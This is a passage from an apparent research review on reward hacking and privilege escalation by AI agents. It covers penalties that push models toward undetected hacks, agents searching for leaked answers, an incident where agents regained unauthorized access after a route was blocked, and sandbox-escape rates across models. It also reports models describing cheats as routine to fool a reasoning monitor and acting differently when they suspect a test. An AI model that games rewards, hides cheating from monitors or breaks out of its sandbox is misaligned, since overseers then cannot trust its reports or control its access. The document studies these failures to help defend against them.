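The model avoided the penalized hack on new tasks almost as completely as on the puzzle. But this hardly affected how often it copied expected answers, which it had never been able to do in the puzzle. Before the reinforcement learning, the totals were about 1% and 12%, so the penalized model still cheated far more than it had at first. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the LeetCode results varied a lot between runs.

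Khalifa and colleagues had used the same puzzle with a different model, and in their experiment a penalty on tampering cut the copying of expected answers by more than half. The results possibly differ because they penalized both kinds of tampering they had identified, so cheating in general was no longer rewarded, while Ward and colleagues left a hack that still earned full reward. A model that is still rewarded for one kind of cheating may be unlikely to learn that cheating is wrong, even if it thoroughly learns to avoid another kind. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, adding the last few routes to a penalty list could reduce cheating more than their number suggests.

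Smaller experiments show the switch more clearly. In one, a tiny model answered questions such as what color a banana is, and earned a bonus for padding its answer with "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor detected all of these except "indeed". The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" when there was no penalty, but consistently used "indeed" when detected padding was penalized. Across six such environments, models penalized for detected hacks still hacked at a high rate, almost always undetected. Leaving the detected attempts out of training instead of penalizing them had a similar result. Ward and colleagues chose these environments, too, because penalties fail in them.

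### Rules that follow each discovery

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* comes close to testing a penalty list that grows as developers discover new routes. In its simulated rule systems, a plan gets no reward if it breaks a rule added after an earlier loophole was found. The model can still propose such a plan, so this resembles a penalty more than a closure. In 32 of the 72 systems, the rules came from real regulations, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents, with historical amendments removed to test how many of the loopholes behind them a model would find again.

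A model in training found 61% of the loopholes. Without training, the same model found 54% when it made as many attempts, and 43% when the experimenters showed it the growing list of rules. Knowing which loopholes no longer earned reward was therefore not enough to direct the model toward new ones. Training directed it toward new ones because each update moved it away from plans that had stopped earning reward.

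Making the penalties inside the rule systems up to 20 times as large delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Making the model's output less varied helped somewhat more, reducing the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% in three of the systems. In the five systems that ran for 100 rounds, the model did not run out of loopholes, but their quality seems to have declined. The best scores mostly came early, and later loopholes often earned less and looked more compliant. These models also did not have the option of an honest report, because their only task was to score as highly as the rules allowed.

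### Suppressing hacks that nobody listed

Ward and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the reward unchanged but controls which parts of the network learn from each attempt. They added two sets of extra neurons to the model. Attempts that the monitor flagged as cheating could alter only one of these sets, and all other attempts could alter both. After training, they removed the set that had learned from the flagged attempts.

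On the number puzzle, the remaining model's rate of cheating of any kind was 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% at the start. Its rate of honest solutions rose from 60% to 79%. The two undetected hacks had never become common, even while the extra neurons were in place. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model was already earning reward by replacing the check, so another hack would have added little. That supports the view that the penalty caused the switch in the earlier runs.

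In some of the six small environments, by contrast, the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training, and removing the extra neurons suppressed these as well as the detected ones. The skills it had learned from the detected hacks apparently overlapped with those it needed for the others. A larger model trained to imitate recorded coding sessions gave a similar result. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the experimenters labeled only a fifth of those. When they later told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of them.

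These results are encouraging because the list of known hacks was incomplete each time. The method can still fail if the unlisted hacks have too little in common with the listed ones. Whether avoidance spreads under a penalty also depends on how much the hacks have in common. Apart from the test with recorded sessions, which was a single run, the tasks needed only one response from the model, whereas a coding agent on a build server may take hundreds of steps.

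Developers who notice a hack early can also undo the learning. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. The company resumed from an earlier version of the model with changed training tasks. Undoing the learning avoids teaching the model to prefer undetected versions of the behavior, but it works only for behavior that somebody notices.

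### Closed leaks in coding tasks

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which developers usually fix by revising what they reward, from gaps in the training environment, which they fix by changing the environment. Coding tasks often have such gaps. Developers typically take an old version of a real software project with a known fault and ask the model to repair it. If they accidentally leave a copy of the repaired version where the model can reach it, the model can find the answer instead of working it out.

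A task's environment may contain several copies of the answer. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models got answers from a project's later history, the output of an earlier build and a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all of these, along with installed copies of the projects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning tasks in a similar way and also giving zero reward to any solution that a second model judged to be a hack. Neither report counts hacks before and after these changes, and Beam's developers made both changes together, so nobody can separate the effect of closing routes from that of withholding reward.

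In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) examined what models do when such leaks are already closed. Nine models each had three attempts at 20 hard tasks from three large software projects. Gui had removed the projects' later history, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. In a typical run, the model began with honest work. When that stalled, it searched the project's history, then less visible parts of the project's records, and finally the rest of the machine. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none searched on two of the easier ones.

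This is substitution after closure within a single attempt, since each dead end led to a wider search. In two of the runs that Gui describes in detail, every search failed. One model then worked out the repair by analyzing the code, and the other settled on a plan in line with the user's request. With all the routes closed, honest work was the best option left, even though the models had clearly not lost the habit of searching.

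Gui attributes this habit to earlier training in environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but Gui did not observe the models' training. Some of the searches may also have been ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8's only search that matched Gui's categories was a check of installed packages during a task about a faulty build, which Gui considers legitimate. The study can't show whether closing the leaks made searching more or less common, because it had no leaky version of the same tasks for comparison. In audits of other models that Gui cites, cutting off the network did not end attempts at shortcuts, but prompts that named the forbidden sources reduced them.

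### Agents in real infrastructure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's staff blocked one route to unauthorized access on July 5, 2026, and that its agents had regained access by other means by July 8. This is evidence that agents can switch to other routes after one is closed. It doesn't show what a training penalty would have done, because the staff changed the system, not the reward.

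The circumstances strongly favored switching. The agents were working on 898 security tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. Honest work on these tasks had almost no value, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. The model's abilities were the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from how it tended to act or what the surrounding software allowed.

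OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. During that run, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of its tools, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the agents did later, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. If training rewards probing, it makes the agent more likely to find each of many routes, including ones no developer has thought of. Penalizing only the specific routes the agent used in training would leave the habit of probing in place.

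An experiment at Anthropic makes the connection more plausible. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. They tested it in a simplified simulation of the July events, with easy routes so that the test measured willingness more than skill. This model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested ever did. A habit of taking shortcuts that were rewarded in training can evidently carry over to a quite different setting. A model trained without such rewards, or differently in other ways, can apparently find an easy route and not take it.

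### Replications with different models

Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during security tests. In September 2026, it published results from two kinds of simulated test that imitate the conditions of those incidents. One was a security exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions in this exercise, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The other involved ordinary software and data work that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

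| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was the exception in the security exercise, with a rate of 82%. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had much lower rates, 31% and 33%, but did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over time. All the rates in the security exercise are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the program that ran it actively tried to provoke bad behavior.

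Anthropic also replayed parts of the real incidents with small changes. In one incident, Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company's system for its assigned target because the two had nearly the same name. The replays began at the point where the model was about to act on that system.

| Information added to the replay | Any action on the system | More than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
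| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so the business record changed little. It also believed that it had permission, and information that contradicted this sharply reduced its actions. These additions removed the apparent authority for every route to that system at once, without closing or penalizing any of them. A list of prohibited techniques can't do that. In the running example, a clear statement that the agent has no authority to change the protected directory would similarly cover the password, the archiver, the script and the container.

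Such statements worked less well on some models. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In another test, the model was told unambiguously that a service it was about to misuse was on the real internet. It never continued on its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This may show restraint, since misusing a simulated service harms nobody, but the model was also looking for the nearest option that the new information did not rule out.

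Anthropic's coding product has a filter that denies dangerous actions, and the company tested what models in these replays would do after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the filter also denied. Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack and went back to gathering information. An internal research model rarely tried to continue, although the filter would have denied only 7% of its actions. The company ran too few of these replays to estimate precise rates, but the results suggest that models with similar access differ in how likely they are to try another route after one is closed.

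The internal model's behavior also depended on whether it had an acceptable way to stop. In the original run, its assigned target disappeared during the exercise, and it looked for others. Anthropic replayed this with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a reason. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. This matches the condition for switching, which is that a model switches only if a substitute is worth more than an honest report.

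### Why newer models overstep less

The largest reported improvement is in a still newer model, Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because the figure counts both outside credentials and outside files, switching between the two can't explain the drop, but the figure would not include a route that used neither.

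Some of the evidence points to broad avoidance. Anthropic had prepared training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned reward only for accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. It left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly out of concern that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Researchers later trained an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind and measured how much it distorted the evidence to justify continuing, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). It averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. The test scenarios differed from the training tasks, so the effect of the training generalized at least somewhat.

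The results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that restraint learned in one setting may not carry over to every other. A model that had learned a general rule about staying within its authority should have done well in both of Anthropic's simulated tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary work, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the security exercises. Anthropic's safety documentation for the model also reports that an outside partner saw it read files outside its sandbox, an incident the company rated low in severity, so the 0% rate of escape attempts in ordinary work is specific to that test. Training may have covered some situations better than others, or the model may apply different standards in security exercises because breaking into things is the assignment.

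Awareness of being tested complicates both readings because it can push the results in either direction. In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their rates may overstate what they would do to real systems. However, a model that suspects its own conduct is being tested has a reason to behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its 3.1% rate could then understate what it would do on an ordinary build server. Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

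The published rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show which routes each model found but chose not to use. A more informative test would give the same model several known routes, penalize one in training, and count how often the model uses each before and after, both in obvious tests and in settings it takes for ordinary work. Ward and colleagues did this kind of count for a number puzzle, but these sources contain no comparable count for routes to higher privileges.

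## How the training environment changes the number of substitutes

An agent in training can use only the routes that its training environment contains, and that environment rarely resembles the systems it will work on later. Coding agents usually train in containers that last for minutes and hold one project, while a company's build server has many users and years of changes. A penalty can therefore work perfectly in training and still fail to cover most of the routes available to the agent later.

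### What a training container leaves out

In the usual coding task, an agent repairs an old version of a public software project. According to Gui, hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one determine the reward. The container needs the project, its dependencies and some tools, but not colleagues, backups or a release process.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each day, one unit of about 160 machines starts around 3 million sandboxes, or isolated environments. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and about one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Each task has its own list of permitted internet services, so an agent may be able to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones.

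| | Typical training container | A company's servers and cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The agent | Developers, administrators, service accounts |
| Services | Those the task needs | Scheduled jobs, pipelines, databases, shared tools |
| Credentials | Ideally none | Passwords, keys and tokens, often in several copies |
| Network | Closed or limited to a list | Links to other machines, accounts and code servers |
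| Lifetime | Minutes to hours | Years |

In some training containers, the agent already runs as root, the administrator account. Huang and colleagues' sample session starts as root, and they designed their file restrictions to apply to root too. Most of the Linux routes described earlier are pointless in such containers because they lead to privileges the agent already has. The remaining boundaries separate the agent from the grader (the program that scores the work), the network, and the host machine that runs the containers.

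Agents test these boundaries. On DeepSeek's platform, they searched the platform's logs and internal channels for answers, and one damaged a file system while trying to get around a file restriction. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents by reinforcement learning, records agents probing their training platform in 25 environments, including 23 of 146 sessions of one security exercise. None obtained credentials.

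A penalty for becoming root never applies to an agent that starts as root. Its developers can penalize tampering with the grader, but that may not teach the agent to leave a colleague's password alone.

### Sparse and rich environments

Developers can secure a sparse environment more easily and are more likely to list all its routes, but an agent trained there meets few kinds of violation. Suppose a company's systems allow ten kinds. A sparse training environment contains two, and the developers penalize both. No violation earns reward, but the agent learns nothing directly about the other eight. A rich environment contains all ten, and the developers recognize and penalize seven. The agent gets more varied examples to learn a general rule from, but the other three kinds can still earn full reward.

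The three rewarded kinds may do more harm than the five extra examples do good. For example, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic trained on 80 exploitable environments still appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader to satisfy, so developers could easily have missed the change. However, the researchers chose all 80 environments because they were exploitable, and an ordinary training mix would contain a smaller share of them.

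Developers could also build an environment with many apparent routes to higher privileges, few of which work. It might contain an expired password in a log, or a script that looks editable but isn't. An agent that tried one of these decoys could be penalized, but it could never succeed and be rewarded. This works only if the scoring procedure detects failed attempts, and a capable agent might learn to tell the decoys from real routes.

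### Five ways to remove routes

An administrator can also reduce the number of routes, in training or on the company's own systems. The table shows five common measures, each applied separately to the build server, which has eleven routes: the archiver, the cleanup script, a container and eight copies of the colleague's password.

| Measure | Routes closed | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the build account's extra privileges | 3 | 8 |
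| Replace the password with credentials that expire | 8 | 3 |
| Grade the agent's work on a separate machine | 0 | 11 |
| Withdraw the colleague's access to the directory | 8 | 3 |
| Rebuild the server every night | 9 | 2 |

A standing privilege is one that an account holds all the time, even when it isn't using it. Removing standing privileges closes routes through careless sudo rules, powerful groups and broad cloud roles, but not routes through other people's credentials. It also means that honest work has to wait for approval more often. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data as part of a wider security effort, for which it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

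**Short-lived credentials** remove routes through old copies. A forgotten copy of a password in a log is useful all year if the password works for a year, but if it works for only one hour, an agent that arrives at a random time that year has a 1 in 8,760 chance of finding it still valid. However, if every build writes a new credential to the log, the latest copy may always work. The company also needs a reliable service to issue credentials, since builds fail when it is down. In security tests, Anthropic asks its partners to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox, so there is no copy inside to find.

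**Grading on a separate machine** removes routes to a higher score through the tests or the grader, but none of the eleven routes to the protected directory. *Maco-RL* isolates the test files and restores them before scoring, so changes to them can't affect the result. Separate grading takes more computing. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, reports that preparing grading environments in advance shortened the wait for them but reserved more processor time, and did not clearly speed up training. An agent can also still pass weak tests with code that handles only the cases they check.

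The colleague's account is a choke point for eight of the eleven routes, so withdrawing its access to the directory closes all eight. But the colleague then can't do work that needs the directory, which is why administrators tend to keep shared accounts and services. Splitting a choke point is less effective than removing it. Suppose an administrator replaces the single middle account in the earlier 4-4-1-4 graph with four, each linking one account in the layer before to one in the layer after. The number of routes falls from 64 to 16, but the number of independent routes rises from one to four, so closing every route takes four removals instead of one.

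Administrators sometimes create choke points on purpose, because one crossing point is easier to guard than several. On DeepSeek's platform, one service carries all traffic between the trusted training machines and the sandboxes. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another training system, in which a privileged component that the agent can't modify enforces the network limits. A flaw in such a component could expose everything it protects.

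Rebuilding from a clean image after each run removes whatever has accumulated since the last rebuild, including anything an agent changed to make its next attempt easier. In the table, the archiver rule and the Docker membership remain because the image includes them for ordinary builds. The loose permissions on the script's folder and the copies of the password disappear, at least until someone recreates them. The main drawback is having to store and deliver the images. The images DeepSeek's platform used in one week totaled more than 130 terabytes.

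A mistake in the environment's image reappears every time the environment is rebuilt. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the example of leftover files that can reveal the answer if developers build a project with the correct repair applied while preparing a task. Every attempt at that task then starts with the same leak, so the agent has many chances to find even a route it is unlikely to discover in any single attempt.

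On this server, the first two measures together close all eleven known routes. They would not close a route through an undiscovered kernel flaw.

### Repairing routes as the agent finds them

Developers rarely know all of an environment's routes in advance. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared repairs made before training with repairs made during it. They planted eight types of flaw, such as tests the agent could edit or expected answers it could read, in 256 coding environments. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model, and a larger model wrote the repairs.

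Before training, the repairing model fixed only nine environments, because the untrained agent had not revealed most of the flaws. Copying each successful repair to similar environments raised the total to 192 but still missed two families. When Lu and colleagues repaired flaws as the agent exploited them, 11 new repairs and 341 copies secured all 256 environments. Cheating fell from an average of 36.9% of attempts over all of training to 0.06%.

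Copying worked well because the environments in each family shared a structure, but a company's scripts and permissions may not share one. A repair can also be too specific. In *Avalon-M1*, when one source of answers was blocked, the agents switched to the next, moving from the project's history to the network. The report recommends repairs that "close the property, not the symptom", which here would mean removing access to the answer through every channel.

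*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) suggests that developers may be able to predict the next substitute. It examines flaws in language models that grade other models' answers. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in training only if it produces answers that exploit the flaw and the grader rewards them. In four runs, the experimenters blocked one flaw to simulate a repair. Predictions recorded before training about which flaw the model would exploit instead were correct in three of the four runs, while predictions based only on how readily the grader accepted each flaw were wrong in all four. For the build server, this would mean checking which routes an agent already tries, as well as which ones exist.

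Repairs in training do not change the systems where the agent will work. Lu and colleagues also started from a model that already cheated in 88.3% of attempts on the training tasks. Once they began repairs, successful cheating on those tasks fell to zero within two steps because the cheats no longer worked. After 80 steps of training with repairs, the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on other tasks whose flaws had not been repaired. A low rate of violations in a well-secured environment is therefore poor evidence about how an agent will behave on an ordinary server.

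### An experiment with planted routes

To measure how far avoidance spreads, experimenters can plant routes with known labels, penalize the agent for using some families of routes in training, and test it on the rest. Much of the material already exists in the Linux machines that Normann and colleagues generated and the AWS practice environments from Datadog Security Labs, which are based on Datadog's catalog and each include a script that confirms the route works. Neither collection tests restraint, so experimenters would have to add ordinary tasks in which escalation is tempting but unnecessary.

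Suppose they choose eight families of routes, four listed and four held out. Copies of one model then train on repairs that sometimes require access the agent lacks. An honest report always earns some reward. The table gives invented rates at which the agent later uses a held-out route when one is available. Before training, the rate is 10%.

| Treatment in training | If avoidance is narrow | If avoidance is broad |
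|---|---|---|
| Listed routes earn reward, held-out routes absent | 30% | 30% |
| Listed routes closed, held-out routes absent | 10% | 10% |
| Listed routes penalized, held-out routes absent | 10% | 2% |
| Listed routes penalized, held-out routes earn reward | 60% | 5% |

The second row is the proper comparison for the third. The third row has a lower rate than the first even if avoidance is narrow, because a penalized agent never learns that escalation earns reward. Closing the listed routes, as in the second row, also keeps the agent from learning this, but without teaching any avoidance. The last row shows whether broad avoidance survives once a substitute starts to earn reward, as it may in a rich environment.

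The experimenters would also need to tell whether an agent is unwilling or unable to use a route. Normann and colleagues' trained model usually failed on the Docker route they had held out, even though becoming root was its task. Experimenters testing for avoidance could easily have mistaken this failure for restraint. One way to check is to tell the agent, in a separate test, to use the held-out route. If it usually succeeds when told to and rarely tries otherwise, it is avoiding the route.

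Other controls include servers with no route to higher privileges and tasks that the agent can complete honestly, which check that it hasn't just become too cautious. The experimenters should also swap the listed and held-out families, since some are more alike than others, and repeat each treatment several times. Some of the tests should look like ordinary work.

### What similar experiments have found

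The experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closest to this design, although its routes lead to a higher score, not higher privileges. After training their models on the eight planted families, they tested them on two new families: answers encoded in the system's settings and answers in a hidden copy of old files.

| Treatment in training | Cheating through settings | Cheating through old files |
|---|---|---|
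| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty or repair | 0% | 52.3% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning | 0% | 55.5% |
| Penalty from checks on what the code does | 0% | 0% |
| Repairs during training | 0% | 0% |

After training with the penalty based on the code's behavior, the model didn't cheat on families it had never seen. But it hadn't cheated on them before training either, and repairs, which penalize nothing, gave the same result. The experiment therefore shows that an effective penalty can keep a general habit of cheating from forming, but not that the model learned to avoid anything new. The penalty also covered all eight families in training, so no unlisted substitute earned reward.

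The penalty that relied on the model's reasoning failed because the model learned to describe its cheats as routine engineering. The checks on behavior gave zero reward to more than ten times as many valid solutions as cheats, mostly because slow but correct programs ran out of time. The model trained with these checks solved 38.3% of other tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46.7% for the model trained with repairs.

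Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied privileges directly using 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers six tools that can do the job, three of which have more privileges than the task needs. Training two models to refuse harmful requests worked as intended but did not consistently reduce their needless use of high-privilege tools, which fell from 68.8% of tasks to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. Training a third model to avoid unnecessary privileges worked much better, cutting its rate from 64.9% to 27.0% on new tasks of the same design. Models seem to learn to avoid unnecessary privileges largely separately from learning to refuse harmful requests.

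Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did not list routes at all. They scored every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions, including writing data, reading secrets and making lasting changes. For each dimension, the excess is

excess = max(highest level used − level the task needs, 0)

If a task needs a privilege level of 0.3 for writing and the agent reaches 0.8, the excess is 0.5, whichever tool it used. A penalty on the privilege gained covers many routes at once if the scoring procedure can detect the gain. Tu and Tu's system inspects each action before and after it runs, so it also counts attempts that it blocks.

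After training on 1,500 tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters completed all 1,020 test attempts without excess privileges, compared with 689 for the untrained model. The 200 test tasks came from families left out of training. Some of the gain probably comes from greater competence, because an attempt counts only if the agent finishes the task. The result is also from the best of three training runs, and the other two did clearly worse in an earlier comparison.

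All these tasks used the same tools and conventions as the training tasks. Yang and colleagues' tasks did not, and on those the trained model used needless privileges in 45.0% of cases, compared with 45.2% for the untrained model. Explicitly instructing the models to prefer lower privileges reduced these rates to 37.9% and 41.2%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modeled on Yang and colleagues' design. Its rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it.
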